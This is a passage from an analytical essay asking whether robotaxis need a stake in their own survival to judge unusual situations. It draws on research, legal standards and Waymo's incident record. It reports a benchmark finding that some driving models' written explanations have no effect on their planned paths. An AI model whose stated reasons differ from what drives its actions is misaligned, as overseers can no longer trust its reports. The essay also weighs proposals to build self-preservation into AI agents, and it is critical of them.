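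Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021), in *AUTO-DISCERN*, tried to write rules that allow for exceptions. They leave recognition to neural networks, which would supply facts such as "the car is in lane 1" and "the light is green". A logic program then chooses the action using default rules, which hold unless a known exception applies. In the textbook example of a default rule, the program infers that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then withdraws that conclusion when the fact that Tweety is a penguin is added.

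The program has 35 driving rules. Under one of them, the car should move to the left lane if an object ahead blocks its lane and it can swerve around the object but not drive over it, unless the left lane isn't clear. Somebody has to supply the fact that a car can drive over a plastic bag but not a rock.

Another rule deals with altered road signs. A strip of tape can make a network read a 35 mph limit as 85. The program compares the limit the network reads with a reasonable speed for that kind of place, and uses the lower figure. A sensible driver in a town would do much the same. The program can also print a proof of each decision, showing the facts and rules behind it.

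Kothawade and colleagues tested the program on hand-labelled scenes from KITTI, a widely used collection of street recordings, but had not used it to drive a real car. Average decision times ranged from about 0.1 seconds on a campus to 0.4 seconds in a city, and the slowest decision took 0.87 seconds. They planned on one decision per second, or one every 20 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

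They claim that the program will in theory never decide wrongly if its rules and inputs are correct, but that is a lot to assume. In one of their own examples, a car behind a slow vehicle should change lanes to go faster unless the other lanes are blocked. At a rolling road block, the patrol car is a slow vehicle, and the lane beside it is clear during part of each zigzag, so the program would presumably try to overtake, much as the Waymo did. The programmers could at least see from the proof which exception was missing and add it in a few lines, but Hogan managed without anyone doing that for him.

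### A safe distance by formula

A less ambitious approach is to leave the choice of action to other software and only forbid dangerous choices. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which expresses five "common sense" rules mathematically. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way when nobody has yielded it. It must be careful where visibility is poor, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

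For the rule about hitting cars from behind, they calculate the smallest safe gap:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / 2bᵣ − v_f² / 2b_f

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it might still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least bᵣ, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. (If the answer is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

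Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during the 1 second it takes to respond. In that second it covers 20 metres at its original speed plus 1 metre from the acceleration, and reaches 22 metres per second. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

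If the gap gets any smaller, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more once its response time is over. In outline, the proof is that the cars can't collide without first coming closer than the safe gap, and from that moment the required braking is enough to prevent a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to confirm the result for cars driving one behind the other.

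No term in the formula stands for the car's own survival. Keeping the gap protects the car, but the gap would be the same for a valuable car as for one about to be scrapped. For this one piece of sensible driving, the car doesn't need a stake in its own survival, or even a programmed penalty for damage to itself.

The common sense comes from the people who choose the numbers and definitions. If they assumed the front car could stop instantly, the safe gap would grow to 81.5 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think would make normal traffic impossible. If they trusted the rear car to brake at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink to about 26 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the scheme as drawing a line between assertive and aggressive driving, and where that line falls depends on what a society accepts.

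People also had to notice where the definitions went wrong. A first attempt might blame the rear car for any collision with the car in front, even though people would blame the front car if it rolled backwards down a hill into the one behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought of this case and changed the definition, so the car only has to apply it.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes, and it covers only collisions that the car itself would cause. Goodall warns against treating freedom from blame as good behaviour. A robotaxi that used an empty shoulder to pass a rolling road block could keep a safe distance from every other vehicle and still do what the police were trying to prevent.

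### Slowing down to find out

Hogan didn't understand his first road block, but he slowed down and watched. Software can learn to do something similar using active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Roughly, the theory is that organisms survive by staying within the limited range of conditions they can tolerate, and that they act to bring about the sensations they would have in those conditions. A fish, for example, acts to keep sensing water. On this account, what an organism prefers depends on what it needs to survive.

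Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, use the mathematics to model human drivers. Several of them work at Waymo, and they suggest that such models could help to test driverless cars or become part of their software. The model scores each possible plan by its expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well a plan's likely results fit the driver's preferences, and epistemic value measures how much the driver can expect to learn from it. The model chooses a plan with a low score.

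Engström and colleagues represent the preference for speed as a bell curve centred on 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. Pragmatic value is the logarithm of this curve, so a car driving at v metres per second loses (v − 10)² / 2 points at each step. The loss is 0.5 points at 9 metres per second and 4.5 at 7.

Now suppose that a parked bus blocks the view, and the driver thinks there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind it. In a simplified calculation that ignores everything else, the value of finding out for certain is

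−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.5

Looking behind the bus is therefore worth about as much as driving one step at 10 metres per second instead of 9. Because both values are in the same units, the model can directly compare the value of gaining information with the value of making progress.

In one simulation, the model slowed down as it approached a bus and sped up once it could see that nobody was behind it. When Engström and colleagues also let the model move sideways, it drifted left in its lane and could see behind the bus about a second earlier, although nobody had written a rule for looking around buses.

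Engström and colleagues chose the model's preferences themselves, rather than deriving them from anything it needs to stay alive. The preferences are to keep to the speed limit, avoid sharp acceleration, stay near the middle of the lane and never come into conflict with a pedestrian. They note that these preferences work much like a reward or cost function. The theory may have come from thinking about survival, but caution and curiosity both appear in a program whose survival is not at stake.

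The model looks for information only about possibilities to which it assigns some probability. When Engström and colleagues set its probability of a hidden pedestrian to zero, it drove past the bus at full speed without trying to look. They compare this with the false confidence of a novice or drunk driver. Similarly, a car that assigned even a small probability to the police holding back traffic would have a reason to wait behind the patrol car and watch, but someone or something would first have to add that possibility to its model. The simulations don't show how to do this, since they allowed for only one possible pedestrian in one possible place.

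### Models that explain themselves

Vision-language models already contain a vast number of such possibilities. Engineers have turned them into driving software, called vision-language-action models, by training them to produce a planned path as well as text. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), these models are particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations because they combine broad knowledge of the world with step-by-step reasoning.

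Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is one example. Its developers argue that software trained to imitate drivers remains brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where it has few examples to learn from and little grasp of causes. They therefore trained the model on explanations that link each driving decision to its cause, then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning and driving that matched it. The reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45%, as judged by another AI model, and the agreement between reasoning and driving by 37%.

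A car that explains itself sensibly seems to be acting for the right reasons. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that impression is reliable. In one example, a car goes through a junction on green while a pedestrian stands at the crossing and another car is parked at the roadside. The car is moving because the light is green. The pedestrian makes no difference yet but would if she stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant.

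Researchers used AI tools and human checks to produce 7,285 questions about street scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. A typical question might be whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models. For 1,000 altered scenes, they also compared each model's planned path with one worked out for the new circumstances.

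The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, while random guessing would score 45.8%. Four models did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the same family as Alpamayo-R1, is built on the same language model as Cosmos-Reason-2 but scored only 36.9%.

How well the 13 models answered questions was almost unrelated to how well they planned. UniDrive-VLA's paths were the closest to those of the human drivers, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but it came seventh on the questions. Its error rose to 2.9 metres when it had to plan for a specified change in the scene.

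In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, with text recommending quite different behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5 still planned the same path, and so did OpenREAD whenever it had the camera images. One scene can't show how common this is, but it shows that a model's explanation can have no effect on its driving. People sometimes misreport their reasons too, so a human driver's fluent explanation doesn't prove why they acted as they did.

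None of the 13 models had anything to lose, yet their scores ranged from 24% to 71%, so these results don't show that the models failed for lack of a stake. Chembu and colleagues trace much of the difference to training. OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA started from the same general model and ended up 9 percentage points apart. Driving models lost the least causal reasoning when their answers were graded separately from their paths during training. All the models were also fairly small, with around 8 billion parameters, and planned from recordings instead of driving.

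Better training may also connect the reasoning to the driving. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 416,119 frames from unusual driving scenes. Each explanation moves from something visible in the picture to what it implies, and then to an action and a path. Training on this set improved the reasoning and the predicted paths across eight models. It also made them faster by an average of 0.32 seconds per frame. A car at 20 metres per second travels 6.4 metres in that time.

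### The careful and competent driver

Courts already judge drivers mainly by their conduct. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a learner who had hit a lamp post and injured the friend teaching her. The court held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though she was doing her best.

This standard is harder to apply to a machine. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) point out in *Mind the Gaps* that "negligence" in law means carelessness or inattention, which are possible only for human minds. Lawyers usually handle technological failures under product liability instead, where the injured person must show that a defect caused the harm. Sartor and colleagues nevertheless want one code of conduct for human and machine drivers, because people reasonably expect a machine that replaces a driver to be at least as safe.

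To address this difficulty, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, and the law professor William Widen propose a legal fiction called the "computer driver" in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). Under the test they set out in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court could find the computer driver negligent if it took less care than we would expect of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

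Suppose a ball rolls into the road and a robotaxi hits the child who follows it. Under product liability, the family's lawyers would probably need experts to find a fault in millions of lines of code or in a neural network. Under Koopman and Widen's proposal, they would only have to show that an attentive driver would have slowed for the ball. Koopman says in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability should keep its usual role but shouldn't be the only remedy for everyday accidents.

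Britain is using a similar comparison to decide which driverless cars to allow on its roads. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, written so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, includes a draft of these principles. It explains that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than average, because the average includes drivers who are distracted or drunk. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

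The UK's draft safety principles describe how driverless cars should behave instead of setting a maximum crash rate. Officials found that people readily explained careful driving in terms of behaviour, and examiners can test behaviour before a car is authorised. Under the ten principles, cars should anticipate hazards, drive in ways that other people understand and recognise their own limits (National Law Review, *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*, 2026). They should also respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, which means recognising that a rolling road block, for example, is an instruction.

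In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne say the requirement that cars be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people is too weak. The phrase is also odd because being considerate usually means caring about people, but an examiner would have to judge a car's consideration by such things as how much room it leaves.

A standard of conduct also has to specify whose conduct the car should match. Suppose a child runs out near a school, and a robotaxi brakes faster than any person could but still hits the child. The car has done well by the standard of an average driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts this with the standard we apply to bus drivers and other professionals. The car has failed by that standard, because a prudent driver would have slowed down before the child appeared. Only the professional standard tests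 whether the car anticipates that a child might run out, which takes common sense.

### What an outward standard leaves out

A human driver who kills a cyclist through carelessness may feel guilty, lose their licence or go to prison. None of this can happen to a computer driver. A court can make its manufacturer pay, but Haugeland would say that nothing in the car has taken responsibility for the driving. A standard based on outward behaviour also can't distinguish between two cars that drive identically when only one of them can be harmed.

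Individual acts of careful driving don't establish how safe a whole fleet is either. A fleet could reduce deaths overall while making the roads more dangerous for cyclists. Koopman and Widen therefore make avoiding negligent driving one of several requirements, including a better overall safety record than human drivers and no shift of risk onto vulnerable people.

According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the government also decided that the British draft didn't need a separate principle for explainability, the ability of a car to give reasons for what it does. *CausalDriveBench* makes that decision easier to defend, since a car could produce a good explanation that had nothing to do with its driving.

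But reasons still matter for safety, because they affect what the car will do next time. A car that stays behind a patrol car only because the shoulder is too narrow will try to pass at the next road block with a wider one. An examiner who sees only the first road block can't tell that anything is wrong. The examiner can find out without inspecting the software by repeating the test with a wide shoulder, then without the flashing lights, and then with an ordinary slow car in place of the police. If the car holds back only when the police are controlling the traffic, it is at least responding to the right thing. Some people will still deny that it has a reason, but they will have to explain how that affects the way it drives.

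## How robotaxis have handled unusual situations

No regulator has published results from a test that repeats the same roadblock with one detail changed. The nearest substitute is the record of Waymo's fleet on public streets. Waymo's crash figures are far better than human drivers', yet its recall reports describe mistakes that few learner drivers would make.

This is partly because crash figures leave out most of those mistakes. Rivers reports eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 in which Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says none of them caused a collision, so they don't affect its crash rate. A stalled car that holds up an ambulance doesn't affect it either.

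### The crash record

The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. "Rider-only" means that nobody sat at the wheel. The researchers counted the crashes that Waymo must report to the federal regulator. They estimated the human crash rate from police records of crashes on surface streets in the same areas, and raised the number of injury crashes to account for unreported ones. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because driving in a city centre is riskier per mile than driving in a suburb.

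| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% |
| Crashes that injure pedestrians | 92% |
| Crashes that injure cyclists | 82% |
| Crashes that injure motorcyclists | 82% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85% |

Serious crashes are rare, so the last figure is uncertain, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still. US crashes kill roughly 1.26 people per 100 million miles driven, or 0.7 per 56.7 million miles. An average human driver would have about an even chance of covering that distance without a death, so we can't learn much about fatal crashes from this comparison.

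Waymo's later figures are similar or better. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries. By May 2026 its cars had driven 170 million miles, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports Waymo's claim to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This is equivalent to the 92% figure, since one-thirteenth is about 8%. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) reports claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

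All of these percentages come from the company, but outsiders have checked some of the evidence. NPR mentions two independent analyses that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes reported in California in 2026, up to 19 November. That raw count mostly reflects how much of the state's driverless driving Waymo does, and it includes crashes that other drivers caused.

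The limits of the comparison matter more than the exact percentages to the question of whether a machine with nothing at stake can judge soundly. Waymo chooses where its cars drive and withdraws them when conditions look bad, while the human drivers in the police records had no such protection. The 56.7 million miles don't include freeways, where the closed-lane incidents took place. Remote staff also helped the cars through some difficult moments, so the result reflects their work as well as the software's.

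The human drivers in the comparison had bodies to protect, and the cars did not. If safe driving in general required having something at stake, the cars should have done worse, but they did much better. Anyone defending the need for a stake therefore has to make a narrower claim, that it is necessary for handling unusual situations.

The crash rate can't settle whether a driverless car judges unusual situations well, because its advantages in ordinary traffic could hide poor judgement. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 80 caused by drink, speed, tiredness or inattention and 20 by misjudging something unusual. A machine that avoids 90% of the first kind but has twice as many of the second would have 8 + 40 = 48 crashes, about half the human total, despite having much worse judgement in unusual situations.

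### Sorting the failures

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, published in June 2026, into hundreds of alleged failures by Waymo's cars. CNN drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos. The alleged failures included cars entering construction zones, failing to yield to pedestrians and getting in the way of emergency crews. Waymo replied that such incidents occurred in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

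The eleven wrong entries should be compared with the number of construction zones and emergency scenes the cars met, not with all rides. Eleven would be alarming if the cars had met 100 closed lanes, but much less so if they had met 50,000.

The best-documented failures have different causes, and many of them put the car in little danger.

| Incident | Most likely cause | Was the car in danger? |
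|---|---|---|
| Driving past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not recognising the signs | To some extent |
| Hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Perhaps not anticipating the child | Hardly |
| Moving off beside a stopped school bus, from September 2025 | Wrong prediction about the bus | No |
| Entering flood water in Texas, April 2026 | Underrating a danger it had detected | Yes |
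| Moving off after losing sight of an officer, May 2026 | Not grasping that the order still applied | Yes |
| Trying to pass a police road block, November 2026 | Not grasping what the police were doing | Slightly |
| Stalling in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Stopping where it did harm, with slow remote help | Hardly |
| Obstructing the response to a shooting in Austin, March 2026 | Being in the way of emergency crews | No |
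| Passing a school bus in Austin, January 2026 | Wrong remote advice | No |

The causes overlap, and some are educated guesses. The causes matter because fear could have helped only if the car had detected a danger.

### Not seeing and not predicting

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and into planned construction zones. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the cars didn't recognise the signs. A car that cared about itself would have done no better, because it still wouldn't have detected a problem with the road.

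Seven more robotaxis drove between the cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. They may have done so because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. If so, giving more weight to the car's own safety could have made things worse, since a car might have swerved away from a fast lorry into a lane full of workers.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade describes riding home in a Waymo with his fiancée in May. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up. He thought they were going to die. Slade was afraid because he had understood the scene, so his fear can't explain how he understood it, though it might have made him brake harder if he had been driving.

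An older recall concerns damage to the car itself. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) covers 1,212 cars that Waymo recalled after a series of minor crashes. Self-preservation ought to help a car avoid barriers, but any ordinary planner already penalizes collisions heavily, so it seems more likely that the software misjudged where the barriers were than that it gave too little weight to avoiding them.

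The Santa Monica collision was similar to the case of the ball in the road, though there was no ball. According to NHTSA (2026), it happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car hit the child. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, says that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and that the child reported minor injuries.

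Waymo said that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its model. This is a good argument that the car reacted better than a person would have, but it doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph before braking.

The car would probably have stopped short of the child if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The square of this car's speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 before the collision. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have brought it to a stop.

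A realistic estimate of the chance that a child was behind each parked SUV might have made the car drive those 2 mph slower, but fear for its own safety wouldn't have.

### A courteous mistake

The school-bus cases are the clearest example of a wrong prediction. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, so that children can cross. Waymo's software was also designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was delaying the bus, and the car moved off to let it proceed.

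NPR reports that a Waymo in Austin drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo linked 12 police citations to a software fault, which caused no collisions.

A self-protective car would have had little reason to wait, because the bus wasn't moving and the road past it was usually clear. Waymo's fix was to prioritize waiting for the bus over not impeding it, which doesn't require the car to feel fear.

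American school-transport officials estimate that human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, tens of millions of times a year. Many of those drivers presumably know what the flashing lights mean but are in a hurry.

### Detecting something without grasping what it means

Floods are the strongest argument for giving a car some fear. In the incident that led to the flood recall, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and kept going at reduced speed, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. In another case, from CNN's investigation, a passenger escaped through the window after a Waymo drove into floodwater (Maxwell's summary doesn't give the depth).

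The water endangered the car itself, so fear might have stopped it at the edge. But a larger penalty for entering deep water should have the same effect, and fear of drowning does not reliably keep people out. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that more than half of flood drownings happen when somebody drives into the water.

As an immediate remedy, Waymo stopped sending cars to places where they might encounter a flooded high-speed road. This was a sensible decision, but the company's staff made it, and the cars were no better at deciding what to do when they reached floodwater.

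A similar case may have occurred at railway crossings in Austin, where the NTSB is reviewing reports that Waymos drove past lowered crossing arms, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. A train endangers any car, so fear might have helped if the software had recognised the arms. Until investigators establish whether it did, the incident isn't evidence for either side.

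The incident in which a police officer disappeared from view is harder to classify. The fullest description is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a short item based on Waymo's recall filing and published on a car-enthusiast site. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at a junction. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

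The crash put the car at risk, so a more cautious car might have stayed where it was, but it would have needed a reason to be more cautious at that junction than at other clear ones. The reason was that an officer had told it to stop and nobody had told it to go. If the software keeps track of that, a simple rule about obeying officers is enough to keep the car stopped.

On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass the police road block on Interstate 280. According to Potter, an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. This incident gives defenders of the stake claim a better argument than one might expect, because a nervous driver who didn't know what a traffic break was would still be frightened by a car swerving across the road with its lights flashing. That driver would correctly hang back, though out of fear rather than understanding.

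Engineers could produce the same caution by adding a penalty for going near any vehicle that moves erratically. The penalty would have the same drawback as nervousness, because the Waymo would still hang back if the swerving vehicle had a drunk driver or if the police waved the Waymo past. The car would have to understand what the other vehicle was doing to know when caution is out of place.

### When stopping does harm

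Stopping is usually the safest option for the car itself, but it can hold up other traffic. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit signals that day, but that many cars sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for a response, adding to the congestion.

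Invented figures show how this can happen to a system that works well on other days. Suppose 70 people are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 a minute. If the requests arrive evenly, no car waits long. If 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits about seven minutes in the middle of a dark junction. Each request may be reasonable, but the cars share the same software and staff, so they all become uncertain together. Human drivers at a dark junction work out among themselves who goes first.

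On 4 July 2026, around a dozen Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) attributes this to heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars were stuck so long that their batteries ran down, and tow trucks had to remove them. Human drivers were presumably stuck in the same traffic, so the gridlock alone isn't good evidence of poor judgement. Any poor judgement came earlier, when the cars drove towards a place that a local would have avoided that evening. A machine that cared about its battery might have left sooner, but it would still have had to foresee the jam. One Waymo also caught fire after driving over fireworks, which a little fear might have helped it avoid.

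A driverless car can do harm by blocking an ambulance while being perfectly safe itself. City leaders in Austin told CNN that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. The cars need not have been in danger. If anything, a fear of damage would have been a reason to stay still, since moving aside might mean mounting a kerb or squeezing past other vehicles. The cars should have responded to the needs of people they had no connection with, which requires information about the emergency and a suitable priority for getting out of the way.

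Some stalls have no known cause. In March 2026, witnesses in FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* said that Waymos got stuck "over and over again" while turning right at one junction. A human driver who got stuck there on Monday would probably take another route on Tuesday. The Waymos failed to learn from experience, but a fleet could share that lesson in seconds if engineers designed it to.

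### Bad advice from a distance

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question that the NTSB quotes as "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

This time the software responded sensibly by stopping and sending the right question to a human assistant. The mistake was the assistant's, who presumably had a job to lose and ordinary concern for children, but was in no personal danger from anything that happened in Austin. We don't know why the assistant got it wrong. A poor camera view, haste or habit would each explain it. Another vehicle had just passed the bus, which may have made it look as if the signals were off.

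Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo and one directly behind it. The other five presumably had human drivers, and having something to lose didn't make them stop either.

The case also makes it harder to rely on remote assistance to supply the judgement the car lacks. Yet Waymo's remedy for the freeway construction zones included more remote assistance for cars that had entered one. That could work well if the staff see enough of the scene and have time to think. Companies haven't published how often remote staff give wrong advice, so we can't tell whether the 12 January incident was rare or common.

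### What the failures say about stakes

The record of robotaxis counts against the claim that they fail because they have no fear for themselves. If that were the cause, we would expect most trouble where the car was in danger. But the crash record suggests that robotaxis avoid collisions, the main danger to a car, better than people do. Many of their embarrassing failures involve an officer, a bus full of children or an ambulance, where the car's own safety is hardly at issue.

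The proportions deserve little weight because these cases are not a random sample. Reporters and regulators are more likely to notice a robotaxi that ignores the police than one that scrapes a post in a car park.

The version about concern for others fits these cases better. Someone who cared about the wounded in Austin would have wanted to clear the road, and someone who cared about children would have hesitated to drive around a bus. But in most of these cases we can also identify missing information, a bad prediction or a wrong priority. We can't tell from the record whether those faults are the whole explanation or symptoms of a lack of concern, because every robotaxi in it lacks concern.

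Other interests can also outweigh concern for people's safety. After the Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes of school buses, it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and asks what standard a company should use when it knows its software is breaking the law. The people who made that decision could care about children in a way no car can, but they also had a business to run.

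Whether a problem returns after a repair is more informative than the failure itself. If the cars lack only particular pieces of knowledge, a given kind of problem should become rare once engineers supply them, but if something more general is missing, it should keep returning in slightly different forms. Waymo finished updating its cars for freeway construction zones on 29 June 2026, and by November they were entering closed lanes again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the latest incidents had come after corrective action and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in other states too, and on 19 November it filed the recall over closed lanes, with the remedy still unfinished.

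The school bus problem followed a similar course at first. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the November 2025 repair, and the agency has opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate (NHTSA, 2026). But Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. If that lasts through another school year or two, it will be good evidence that the cars needed better software around school buses rather than something at stake, but it won't show how they will handle the next situation nobody anticipated.

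## Self-preservation in the design of safe agents

Giving driverless cars something to lose might make them safer, even if having nothing to lose isn't why they fail. Designers could make a car look after its own equipment, or go further and try to build a machine that is afraid for itself.

### What a car might gain

A car that neglects its own condition is dangerous to everyone near it. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres. If worn brakes reduce its deceleration to 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres, and it would have to travel at no more than about 16 metres per second to stop within 25. Mud on a lidar sensor creates a similar problem, because the software detects obstacles later.

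Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent in the physical world has to keep track of the condition of its sensors and motors, which can change and aren't perfectly reliable, and of how far it can trust its own predictions. They suggest simulations in which damage makes the sensors less precise and low energy weakens the limbs. An agent trained this way would have a reason to protect the equipment it depends on.

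This is a good argument for making a car monitor itself, but it doesn't show that the car needs an interest in surviving. When the brakes fail, the sensible thing is to stop driving and wait for a tow truck. A car whose only aim is to carry people safely already has enough reason to do that.

Self-preservation might also make a car careful in conditions that nobody prepared it for, because a mortal agent has a reason to avoid whatever it can't undo. But an event can be trivial for the car and irreversible for someone else. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station is in no danger itself, but it may delay the fire engines until somebody in a burning house can no longer be saved. A collision that kills a cyclist may only break the car's headlamp. The car's caution will protect other people only if its decisions also take their losses into account.

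### Whether empathy needs vulnerability

Some researchers think a machine must be vulnerable itself before it can properly care about harm to others. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) object that most work on artificial empathy deals with recognising emotions or responding suitably and leaves out feeling. A human sociopath can learn both skills and still hurt people. The researchers conclude that machines need artificial vulnerability, and full empathy based on it, to avoid harmful and irreversible decisions.

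Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote that paper, says in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI system must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In his design, undesirable actions would upset the system's homeostasis and good ones would restore it.

Research on psychopathy gives the argument some support. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, compares AI agents with psychopaths who pursue their goals rationally but feel little guilt or compassion. She cites a study that found that psychopaths tolerate more pain, and links this to their indifference to other people's pain. Perhaps someone who barely minds being hurt finds it hard to understand why other people mind it.

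But the comparison also counts against the proposal. Psychopaths can be injured and killed, so they have a stake in their own survival. The kind Nerantzi has in mind look after their interests very competently, yet they still lack empathy. A machine with self-preservation and nothing else might therefore be closer to a psychopath than today's machines are, which have no interests of their own to put first.

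Simulations also suggest that having needs of its own isn't enough to make an agent help others. The simplest one in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* is based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent controls all the food and at each step can eat or pass some to its partner, which can only wait. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row. The agent with the food rarely passed any until the experimenters added half of its partner's drive to its own.

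We can use the numbers in this simulation to separate the effect of the link from that of the agent's own hunger. An agent's drive is about 3.0 when hungry and 0.05 when well fed. If both agents are hungry, eating lowers the first agent's combined drive by about 2.9, and passing the food lowers it by only half as much. The first agent should therefore eat first, judging by the immediate benefit. An agent with the same link but no hunger of its own would pass the food at once.

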